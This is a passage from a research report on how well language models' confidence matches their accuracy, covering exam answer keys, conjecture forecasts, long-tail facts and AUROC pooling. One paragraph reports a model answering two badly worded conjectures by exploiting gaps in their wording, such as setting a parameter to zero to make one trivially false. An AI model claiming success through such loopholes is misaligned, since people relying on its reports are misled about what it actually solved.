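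However, filtering cannot explain most of the early overconfidence. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam, so it was not used to select the questions, yet it got 7.8% right with a calibration error of 75. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also released later, had a calibration error of 72. Both errors may be higher because newer models fail on some of the same questions as the models used for filtering, but these two models were still far too confident on questions that were hard for them.

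### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys inflate measured overconfidence here as they did on GSM-Hard. If a share $w$ of the keys is wrong, and a model's true accuracy $a$ is the same on those questions as on the rest, its measured accuracy is $(1-w)a$. Its confidence doesn't change, so

$$\text{added gap} = w \times a$$

This assumes that the model never matches a wrong key by making the same mistake. The added gap is proportional to true accuracy, so wrong keys affect strong models much more than weak ones. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, GPT-4o's measured accuracy of 2.7% would correspond to a true accuracy of 3.6%, and the wrong keys would have added less than 1 point to its gap. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, they would add 12.5 points. Wrong keys therefore explain almost none of the gap in the early results, but they matter for the current leaderboard.

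Keeping only questions that models get wrong also raises the share with wrong answer keys. A model that correctly solves such a question is marked wrong, so the question passes as "too hard". If 4% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 2,800 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 22%. Human reviewers would have to remove them, but the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The nearly 29% figure comes from an audit of the text-only questions in those two subjects by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. Phan and colleagues partly replicated the finding, with an error rate of 18% in their own check.

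Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They verified 668 questions without changes, corrected and verified 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. The table compares results before and after the corrections, first on all text questions and then on those where the question or answer changed.

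| Model | All questions: accuracy | All questions: calibration error | Corrected questions: accuracy | Corrected questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70 → 39 |
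| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66 → 57 | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

After Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer keys, accuracy on the full set rose by 8 to 12 points and calibration error fell by 7 to 10, while mean confidence barely changed. Some answers marked wrong under the old keys had been correct. But calibration error fell only from 45 to 36 points for GPT-5.2 and from 56 to 49 for Gemini 3 Pro, so most of the measured miscalibration did not come from the keys that were corrected. Some of the 689 uncertain questions probably still have wrong keys, which would account for a little more.

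Dividing the accuracy gain on all questions by the gain on the corrected questions gives the share of questions that were corrected. That share is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95 / 38.04) and between 24% and 29% for the other models.

Once corrected, these questions were easier than the exam as a whole for all seven models. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered 47.5% of them correctly, compared with 36.4% of the whole exam. This would be expected if many of the questions had passed the difficulty check only because their original answer keys were wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models to propose some of the repairs, so the higher scores may partly reflect models agreeing with keys that models helped write. Experts made the final choice, which limits this bias but doesn't rule it out.

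Errors in a question can lower a model's confidence. When Zhai and colleagues corrected faulty question statements, mean confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. The models had apparently detected some of the contradictions and missing conditions.

### Newer versions and newer scores

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a fork of the exam that it updates with community feedback. Over the previous year it had cleaned up the questions and replaced some easy ones with harder ones from a reserve. Cleaning up the questions should reduce the gap caused by wrong answer keys. Replacing easy questions may bring back the filtering effect, because if "easy" means easy for current models, the hard replacements take the place of questions those models tend to answer correctly. Calibration errors on HLE-Rolling would therefore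 not be directly comparable with those on the original exam.

Scores for the newest models usually include only accuracy. Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking arm, lists top accuracies of 60.6% and 55.0% on a version called Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond), followed by 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. On the original exam, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% in August 2026. These figures don't measure how well calibrated the models are, as the two models at 46% illustrate.

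Refusals complicate the calibration error of such models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam despite refusing 9% of the questions, so it correctly answered 58% of those it attempted. A refusal normally contains no confidence score. If graders applied the exam's rule of recording a missing score as 100%, the refusals would count as fully confident errors and add 9 points to the overconfidence gap, even though the model had not misjudged anything.

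### A hundred open conjectures

Exam questions have known answers, so a model's confidence concerns an answer it has just given. A mathematician choosing a research problem needs a forecast of whether the model can solve it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes.

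Researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove in one or two focused sessions. Half were meant to be little known and half somewhat known in the field. On 12 August 2026, before the main attempts, the model gave each conjecture a probability of success between 50% and 99%. The same model family then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, numerical computation and several copies running in parallel. A separate copy checked each claimed solution, and the researchers had every accepted proof formalised in Lean, a computer proof checker.

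The main analysis excluded 13 of the 100 conjectures. Eight of these had been solved before the forecasts, though the list wrongly described five of the eight as open. The model had solved two of the eight while compiling the list, one by finding that a high-dimensional cube violates a conjectured limit on a weighted surface area. Other people had solved the remaining six.

Five more conjectures had faulty statements, and three of these did not pose a clear true-or-false question. The model answered the other two as written, but only by using a gap in the wording. In one, it set a parameter to zero, which made the equation hold for every function and the conjecture trivially false. Khaitan and colleagues did not count that as solving the intended problem.

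The model solved 9 of the 87 conjectures left after exclusions, or 10.3% (95% interval 5.5% to 18.5%). Its mean forecast was 61.7%, or about 54 solutions, which is 51 percentage points too high. The exclusions matter little, since the uncorrected count was 13 out of 100 against a mean forecast of 62.4%, a gap of 49 points.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved | Solutions expected with the odds divided by 16 |
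|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 2.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 1.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 2.4 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 1.8 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 0.4 |

The model was overconfident in every band, but it solved a larger share of the conjectures it had rated at 70% or more than of the rest. The AUROC was 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% and 5 of the other 70.

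The last column, which is not from the study, shows the expected successes after dividing the odds of every forecast by 16. This moves the whole calibration curve, as a lower base rate would, to test whether such a shift is enough to describe the results. The expected total falls to 9, and the expected numbers in each band are close to the actual ones. There is no sign of the flatter curve that a weak ranking would produce, but nine successes are too few to rule one out, and the study has no set of easier problems for comparison.

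The ranking is uncertain for the same reason. Two of the solved conjectures were solved with one compactness argument and three others with one family of techniques, so the nine successes represent only about six independent ones. Khaitan and colleagues resampled the conjectures in groups of related problems and got a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value for random guessing. Eight of the nine successes came from the little-known half of the list. Differences in effort may also have affected the ranking, because nobody fixed how much work each conjecture received. If the model worked harder on the conjectures it had rated highly, that extra work would have made its forecasts look more accurate.

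Much of the gap comes from how the problems were selected. Forecasts below 50% were not allowed, so even a model that gave every conjecture the minimum would have been 40 points overconfident at this success rate. Most of the error therefore came from the model's belief that it could find 100 open conjectures with even odds of success. Choosing the most promising problems also favours those whose chances the model has overestimated. A forecaster with random errors and no overall bias would be too optimistic about its own shortlist, just as the noisy judge described earlier was too optimistic about answers reported at 90%. It is unknown how the model would rate conjectures it considers unlikely to be resolved. If it gives hopeless ones low probabilities, its AUROC over a full range of conjectures could be higher than 0.714.

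The model's typical mistake was to treat a promising reduction as nearly a proof. It gave its only 90% forecast to a problem about a minimal hypersurface, a higher-dimensional analogue of a soap film, but only reduced the problem to inequalities it could not prove. It reduced a conjecture rated at 85% to the signs of two explicit quantities but got no further.

These forecasts came before the attempts, unlike the confidence in an exam answer. After the attempts, the model was much more careful. It claimed no solution for the 75 conjectures that stayed open, and the 11 answers it produced after the forecasts, including 2 that relied on faulty wording, were correct for the statements as written. A 90% threshold on the forecasts would have selected only one conjecture, which the model failed to solve, but its finished claims were reliable once a separate copy had checked them. A model can therefore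 be overconfident about what it can solve without being overconfident about what it has solved, at least when it has weeks to work and a way to check the result.

Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, and stronger ones have followed, including GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model would presumably solve more of the same 87 conjectures. If it made the same forecasts, its gap would shrink even though its judgement had not improved, as may have happened on Humanity's Last Exam. A new list would be a harder test, because a stronger model could also pick more ambitious problems.

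## Long-tail facts

A long-tail fact is one that rarely appears in a model's training text. Questions about such facts usually look no different from easy ones, unlike open conjectures, which are visibly hard. For example, "Who directed this film?" has the same wording whether the film is famous or obscure.

Web text repeats a few facts often and mentions most others only a few times. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that researchers define the long tail in different ways, mostly by frequency. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers estimate frequency from public sources. Some use monthly views of an entity's Wikipedia page, and others count the documents that mention two entities together. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, count the facts that Wikidata, a public database, records about each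 entity. In each category, such as artists, the top 20% of entities account for about 80% of the facts, and the other entities form the tail.

Page views and co-occurrence counts can give different estimates of how rare a fact is. Einstein's birthplace is a much more common fact than his tailor's name, but page views rate them the same because both are about Einstein. Counting the texts that mention Einstein together with each answer would show the difference.

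Badhe and colleagues describe how training loses rare facts. Each appearance of a fact changes the model's weights slightly, so a rare fact leaves a weak trace that updates from more common text can overwrite. Training also rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. In a sentence about someone born in 18th-century France, for example, "peasant" is a good guess on average, even if that person was something else.

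A model has more signs that it might be wrong when it does a hard calculation than when it recalls an obscure fact. The calculation may contain large numbers or need many steps, and the model can check its working. Recalling a fact takes one step and leaves no working to check.

### Popular wrong answers

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. They measured confidence as the plain average of the answer's token probabilities. Each cell gives accuracy, then mean confidence.

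| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94%, 99% | 72%, 95% | 35%, 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72%, 90% | 36%, 79% | 13%, 60% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40%, 82% | 26%, 78% | 10%, 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21%, 75% | 12%, 79% | 4%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47%, 88% | 25%, 87% | 7%, 82% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44%, 88% | 19%, 84% | 8%, 80% |

Every model was overconfident on every set. From the film questions to the basketball player questions, Llama's confidence fell about half as much as its accuracy (β of 0.52), and ChatGPT's fell a third as much. Three of the Qwen models had a β between 0.14 and 0.23, and Qwen2.5 7B became more confident as its accuracy fell from 21% to 4%. The sets differ in more than rarity, since the answers are cities in one set and people or bands in the others.

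Ni and colleagues propose a mechanism that runs as follows:

1. The model has rarely seen the film and its director together, so the right name gets little probability.
2. Another name fills the gap. It may be a better-known director, or someone the model has often seen mentioned with the film, such as its producer.
3. The familiarity that made the model produce this name also gives its tokens a high probability, so the wrong answer comes with high confidence.

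To test the second step, they measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page linked to it, and association by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the question's subject and the answer. The basketball results fit the second step well. For the five open models, the wrong city was more popular than the right one in 69% to 79% of errors. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different cities, with a median popularity of 186, against 75 for the correct cities.

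The evidence from films and songs is much weaker. The open models' wrong answers were more popular than the right ones in 44% to 64% of cases, but a name drawn at random from the right answers in the same dataset would also be more popular than the right one about half the time. The wrong directors ChatGPT named were mostly obscure, with a median popularity of 5, compared with 21 for the right directors. The wrong name appeared with the subject more often than the right name did in only 5% to 16% of the open models' errors on films and songs.

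In the third step, Ni and colleagues correlated confidence with each measure among wrong answers only, after removing what the other measures explained. Confidence rose with co-occurrence on films (correlations of 0.18 to 0.50) and songs (0.14 to 0.66), but not on basketball players (−0.10 to 0.04). The correlations were no weaker for Qwen2.5 32B than for the 7B version. Confidence correlated less strongly and less consistently with answer popularity, and for ChatGPT this correlation was slightly negative on all three sets.

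No dataset strongly supports both steps. For basketball players, wrong answers were clearly more popular than the truth, but popularity hardly predicted confidence. Ni and colleagues attribute this weak relationship to a lack of variation, since nearly all the cities that models named were popular, and players and cities rarely appear together in Wikipedia. That explanation is plausible, but the two steps remain untested together.

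Co-occurrence is still useful for catching errors, because right answers usually appear with the subject far more often than wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 7B on films, the median right answer appeared with its subject in 24 documents, and the median wrong answer in 0. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to estimate correctness from token-level confidence and co-occurrence, which raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. With all their popularity measures, mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Isotonic regression on token-level confidence alone lowered that mean to 0.305, so most of the drop can be achieved without popularity data.

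### Is popularity the cause?

Ni and colleagues state that their findings are correlational and that they could not see the models' training data. The confidence measure, which averages token probabilities, may also produce part of the correlation by itself. If a model gives "Steven" a probability of 30% and then "Spielberg" 100%, the average is 65%. An obscure director's surname is harder to predict from the first name, so that answer would get a lower average even if its first token also got 30%.

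An experiment that varies the popularity of the answer options while keeping the question fixed is better evidence of cause. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) built several multiple-choice versions of each question. In one version, all three wrong options had more Wikipedia page views than the right one, and in another they all had fewer.

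| Model | Accuracy, wrong options more popular | Accuracy, wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The two frontier models scored about 9 points lower when the wrong options were popular, but the four small models' scores did not drop. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. When they combined one very popular wrong option with two of medium popularity, the small models scored 3 to 6 points lower than with randomly chosen options.

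The paper's main evidence for a popularity bias is a correlation of −0.89 between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option. The design largely guarantees this figure, because if every wrong option is more popular than the right one, choosing a more popular option is the same as answering incorrectly.

The confidence results have a similar problem, because few right answers in the dataset are very popular, so a very popular choice was almost bound to be wrong. Across the open models, accuracy was 45% when the chosen option was unpopular and 3% when it was very popular, while confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. The flat confidence still counts against the idea that popularity raises confidence much in this format. It also means that the models' confidence did not help identify famous wrong answers.

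### Recommending products that may not exist

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested rarity in a commercial setting. Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each received a user's 30 most recent interactions and recommended ten more items, with a stated confidence. A recommendation counted as a hit if the item existed in the catalogue, whether or not it suited the user.

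Ravikumar compared Amazon toys and games users whose next item was popular with those whose next item was rare. Mistral's hit rate was 52.1% for popular items and 28.2% for rare ones, and Claude's was 50.0% and 40.0%. Mean confidence hardly changed. The calibration error rose from 0.342 to 0.588 for Mistral and from 0.238 to 0.349 for Claude.

Ravikumar found a large effect in only one of the three catalogues. On Yelp's local businesses, the error rose from 0.066 to 0.098 for Mistral, barely changed for Claude and fell slightly for Llama. On MovieLens, a film catalogue, too few users chose a rare item next to test the effect. The comparison also measures rarity only indirectly, because Ravikumar grouped users by the popularity of the item they chose next, not of the items the model recommended.

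Mean confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every combination of model and catalogue, while hit rates ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident on MovieLens and overconfident by 24 to 43 percentage points on the toy catalogue.

The models were probably not estimating whether an item was in the catalogue, since they could not see it. Ravikumar thinks they rated the general quality of their recommendations. On Yelp, a prompt that mentioned the catalogue changed both hit rates and confidence, raising Llama's confidence by 10 points and lowering Claude's by 14. The flat confidence may therefore come partly from an unclear question, which would be easier to fix than a model's inability to recognise rare items. Matching titles to toys was also error-prone. The automatic judge disagreed with a human on 22% of the Amazon items checked.

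### Easier and harder fact sets

Stated confidence on factual questions gives a more direct test. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. PopQA emphasises long-tail facts, and SimpleQA's writers chose questions that expose factual errors. When GPT-5 mini declined to answer, the researchers made it guess, so the results cover every question.

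GPT-5 mini's accuracy was about 85% on TriviaQA, 45% on PopQA and 10% on SimpleQA-Verified, with calibration errors of 0.026, 0.131 and 0.438 respectively. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 88%, 58% and 54%. Its confidence would then have fallen by 30 points from TriviaQA to PopQA, where accuracy fell by 40, but by only 4 points from PopQA to SimpleQA-Verified, where accuracy fell by another 35. A team tracking average confidence would notice the move to PopQA but hardly notice the move to SimpleQA-Verified.

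Zong and colleagues also ranked PopQA questions by the page views of their target entities and compared the top third with the bottom third. This isolates rarity better than comparing different benchmarks. The last column is again based on the assumption that all of the calibration error is overconfidence.

| Model | Facts | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
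| GPT-5 mini | Common | 59.7% | 0.073 | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | Rare | 30.1% | 0.201 | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | Common | 54.0% | 0.264 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | Rare | 21.3% | 0.479 | 69% |

These figures give a β of 0.57 for GPT-5 mini, about the same as the average on LifeEval, and 0.34 for GPT-4o mini. Both models apparently lowered their confidence on rare facts, but not by enough.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured stated and token-level confidence on the same questions from SimpleQA, PopQA and NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions). Each cell gives the expected calibration error, then AUROC.

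| Model and measure | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, stated | 0.289, 0.808 | 0.322, 0.739 | 0.327, 0.791 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, stated | 0.557, 0.734 | 0.312, 0.711 | 0.306, 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, token-level | 0.691, 0.712 | 0.339, 0.718 | 0.324, 0.811 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, P(True) | 0.578, 0.493 | 0.351, 0.523 | 0.341, 0.563 |
| Qwen3-235B, stated | 0.458, 0.527 | 0.455, 0.632 | 0.497, 0.656 |
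| Qwen3-235B, token-level | 0.434, 0.783 | 0.433, 0.680 | 0.466, 0.780 |
| Qwen3-235B, P(True) | 0.319, 0.605 | 0.364, 0.656 | 0.295, 0.536 |

As expected, GPT-OSS-120B has a much larger calibration error on SimpleQA than on NQ-Open by every measure. GPT-5 mini does not show this pattern, although it got only about 20% of SimpleQA right and nearly 60% of NQ-Open. This is probably because Tao and colleagues left declined questions out of the calibration error, and a model that declines the questions where its confidence is lowest will look better calibrated on the rest. This may also explain why GPT-5 mini's error was so much higher when Zong and colleagues forced it to guess.

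Larger models were also poorly calibrated on SimpleQA. The calibration error of stated confidence was 0.431 for GPT-5 and 0.495 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's AUROC was 0.492, no better than chance.

Token-level confidence, the probability a model assigns to the wording of its answer, often separates correct factual answers from incorrect ones better than stated confidence does. On PopQA, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.83 for token-level confidence and 0.65 for stated confidence in models without extended reasoning, and 0.88 and 0.68 in reasoning models. Token-level confidence was still badly calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.41 and 0.30 for the two groups, respectively.

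In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) offers a reason for the difference. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median AUROC difference was 0.13 when the models chose from ten verbal categories. Token-level confidence predicted both about equally well. On this account, stated confidence mainly reflects how willing a model is to commit to an answer.

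Token-level confidence can also rank answers badly on very rare facts. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on rare diseases. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the AUROC of token-level confidence fell from 0.79 on less rare diseases to 0.36 on the rarest, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The model's stated confidence ranked the same answers well, with an AUROC of 0.905, but the stated confidence of a 7-billion-parameter model reached only 0.571. Models got at most 5% of the rarest cases right, so the AUROCs for those cases depend on very few correct answers.

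### What token probabilities reveal about rare names

Models' token probabilities reflect how rare a name is. Draetta and colleagues gave six open models the names of common entities, such as London, and of rare ones, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel. They measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a higher value means more uncertainty. Rare names had higher perplexity. When the models wrote sentences from supplied facts, perplexity was also almost always higher for facts involving rare entities.

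Models' answers seem to reflect little of this uncertainty. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, token-level confidence was higher for questions about more popular films, songs and players in every combination of model and dataset, but the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.26. A model also can't rely on an unfamiliar name as a warning when the question is about a rare fact connected to a famous person, such as who Einstein's tailor was.

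### Tests that reward declining to answer

Researchers seldom publish confidence figures on factual questions for the newest models, but there are results on when these models decline to answer, which are indirect evidence about confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) strengthened Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signal, and the model declined fewer questions. When they weakened the signal, the model declined more.

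*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its 6,000 questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues reproduce, asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

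The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports accuracy and a net score, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrong and left at most 10% unanswered. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time.

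Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it did not get right. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. About 24% of the answers Claude Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 knew more facts, but it was the riskier model for a team that accepts every answer a model gives.

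## Whether confidence still ranks errors on hard questions

Recalibration can correct inflated confidence, but not a poor ranking of right and wrong answers. A single AUROC for a whole question set is an uncertain guide to that ranking, because it mixes a model's ability to recognise questions it is likely to get wrong with its ability to recognise that a particular answer is wrong. A confidence score that reflects only question difficulty can have a high AUROC on a set of mixed difficulty, yet be useless for separating right from wrong answers on a uniformly hard set.

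### Why a pooled AUROC misleads

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The model gets the first question right nine times, and all ten responses score 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten responses score 0. Pooling the responses gives 10 right and 10 wrong, or 100 pairs of one right and one wrong response. The right response has the higher score in 81 pairs and the same score in 18. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.9. But within each question every response has the same score, so AUROC is 0.5.

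In general, let $N_{\text{same}}$ be the number of right–wrong pairs that come from one question, and $A_{\text{same}}$ the share of them in which the right response scores higher, with ties counting half. Define $N_{\text{diff}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ the same way for pairs from different questions. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

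In the example, 18 pairs come from the same question and have an $A_{\text{same}}$ of 0.5, while 82 come from different questions and have an $A_{\text{diff}}$ of 0.99.

AUROC can be lower on a hard set simply because the easy questions have been removed. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every easy question and 60% on every hard one, and gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. Its AUROC is 0.81 on an equal mix of easy and hard questions but 0.5 on the hard questions alone, even though its answers and stated confidence on those questions are the same in both cases. A lower AUROC on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has become worse at judging its own answers.

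Pooling data can also rank two methods in the wrong order. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) links this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data reverses within each group. A method can score better than another on the pooled data by ranking the easiest examples first, yet score worse on each part separately.

### Recognising hard questions and recognising wrong answers

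Zhou and colleagues measured the two abilities separately in five open models. They collected 512 responses from each model to each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025 and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. After they removed responses without a usable answer, 641,173 remained.

They compared four token-level scores, each averaged over the whole response. Maximum log probability uses only the most likely token at each position. Negative entropy depends mostly on the few most likely tokens. Self-certainty averages the negative log probabilities of the top 20 tokens, so it is high when the lower-ranked ones are very unlikely. Logit gap is the log probability of the top token minus that of the twentieth. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.000001, the gap is 13.7.

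The table gives the results for two of the scores, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | Logit gap, within one question | Logit gap, pooled | Maximum log probability, within one question | Maximum log probability, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.493 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.846 | 0.501 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.836 | 0.667 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.763 | 0.471 | 0.562 |
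| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.684 | 0.508 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.799 | 0.528 | 0.697 |

Qwen3-8B's maximum log probability had a respectable pooled AUROC of 0.728, but it did not separate right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance within a question. Pooled AUROC doesn't show this because 99% of the right–wrong pairs come from different questions.

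Zhou and colleagues measured how well certainty identifies hard questions by taking pairs of questions that a model answered correctly at different rates and counting how often the question with the higher success rate also had the higher average certainty. With logit gap as the certainty score, the share was 0.740, compared with 0.615 for telling responses to the same question apart. The question-level figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, question set and score, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34 of them.

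Much of this advantage came from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. When Zhou and colleagues dropped those questions, the 0.740 fell to 0.666, and the advantage over the within-question figure was no longer clear. For Gemma 4-26B, the question-level figure fell from 0.732 to 0.498. The remaining responses and their scores were the same as before. Because they removed the hardest questions as well as the easiest, this isn't a pure test of moving to a hard set, but it confirms that a narrower range of difficulty is enough to make ranking look worse.

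The first 1,000 tokens of a response identified hard questions almost as well as the full response did (0.723 against 0.740), but short openings barely helped distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. The end of the response was better for this, with the logit gap over the last 5% of tokens reaching a within-question AUROC of 0.651.

Zhou and colleagues applied both findings, using certainty in the opening of a response to decide how many responses to draw for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Compared with a majority vote over 256 responses, this cut generated tokens by 82% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

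Token scores also depend on things that have little to do with correctness. Digits, symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty than words in every model, and the later pieces of a long word usually had higher certainty than the first. A response full of arithmetic can therefore score higher than one written mostly in words without being more likely to be right.

### What matters to a reviewer

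The team with the 90% threshold gets one answer per question, so every right–wrong pair comes from two different questions. $N_{\text{same}}$ is therefore zero, and the pooled AUROC is the relevant figure. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that allow one attempt per problem, where a score that reflects only difficulty can do very well. The poor within-question results matter more when someone draws many responses to one question and wants to pick the best.

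A token score that only detects hard questions is still useful to the team, as long as the questions vary in difficulty. It is less useful when someone has already sorted the questions and sends the model only the hard ones.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) is more encouraging than the token-score results. It compared right and wrong attempts only on questions with the same difficulty score, across nine benchmarks and four models, and stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. But the paired attempts could come from different questions, and two questions with the same score may not be equally hard for a given model, so some of the 0.74 may still reflect differences in difficulty.

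### The same model on easier and harder sets

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, take the most common answer, and use the share of samples that gave that answer as the confidence. If six of eight samples give the same answer, its confidence is 75%.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured both this signal and stated confidence in three open reasoning models. The table shows AUROC for a single stated confidence and for agreement among eight samples. Accuracy is for single answers, and the number of questions in each set is in brackets.

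| Model | Measure | GSM8K (1,319) | MMLU-Pro maths (1,351) | AIME 2024 and 2025 (60) | GPQA Diamond (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy | 94.2% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 65.7% |
| | Stated | 0.696 | 0.809 | 0.576 | 0.781 |
| | Agreement | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.924 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3-30B | Accuracy | 95.4% | 94.5% | 82.0% | 69.8% |
| | Stated | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.563 | 0.681 |
| | Agreement | 0.597 | 0.741 | 0.880 | 0.759 |
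| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Accuracy | 92.9% | 91.8% | 66.1% | 58.7% |
| | Stated | 0.695 | 0.789 | 0.853 | 0.777 |
| | Agreement | 0.767 | 0.834 | 0.897 | 0.747 |

Whether stated confidence ranks errors less well on harder questions depends on which easier benchmark is used for comparison. From GSM8K to GPQA, the AUROC of stated confidence rose by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-8B and barely changed for Qwen3-30B. From MMLU-Pro maths to GPQA, it fell by 0.01 to 0.08 for all three models.

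The AUROC on GSM8K, the easier set, may be misleadingly low. *KisMATH* found wrong answers or ambiguous wording in 2% of a sample of GSM8K problems, and these models got only 5% to 7% wrong. Faulty questions could therefore account for up to about a third of their recorded errors. Marking right answers as wrong lowers AUROC on GSM8K and makes the harder set look better by comparison.

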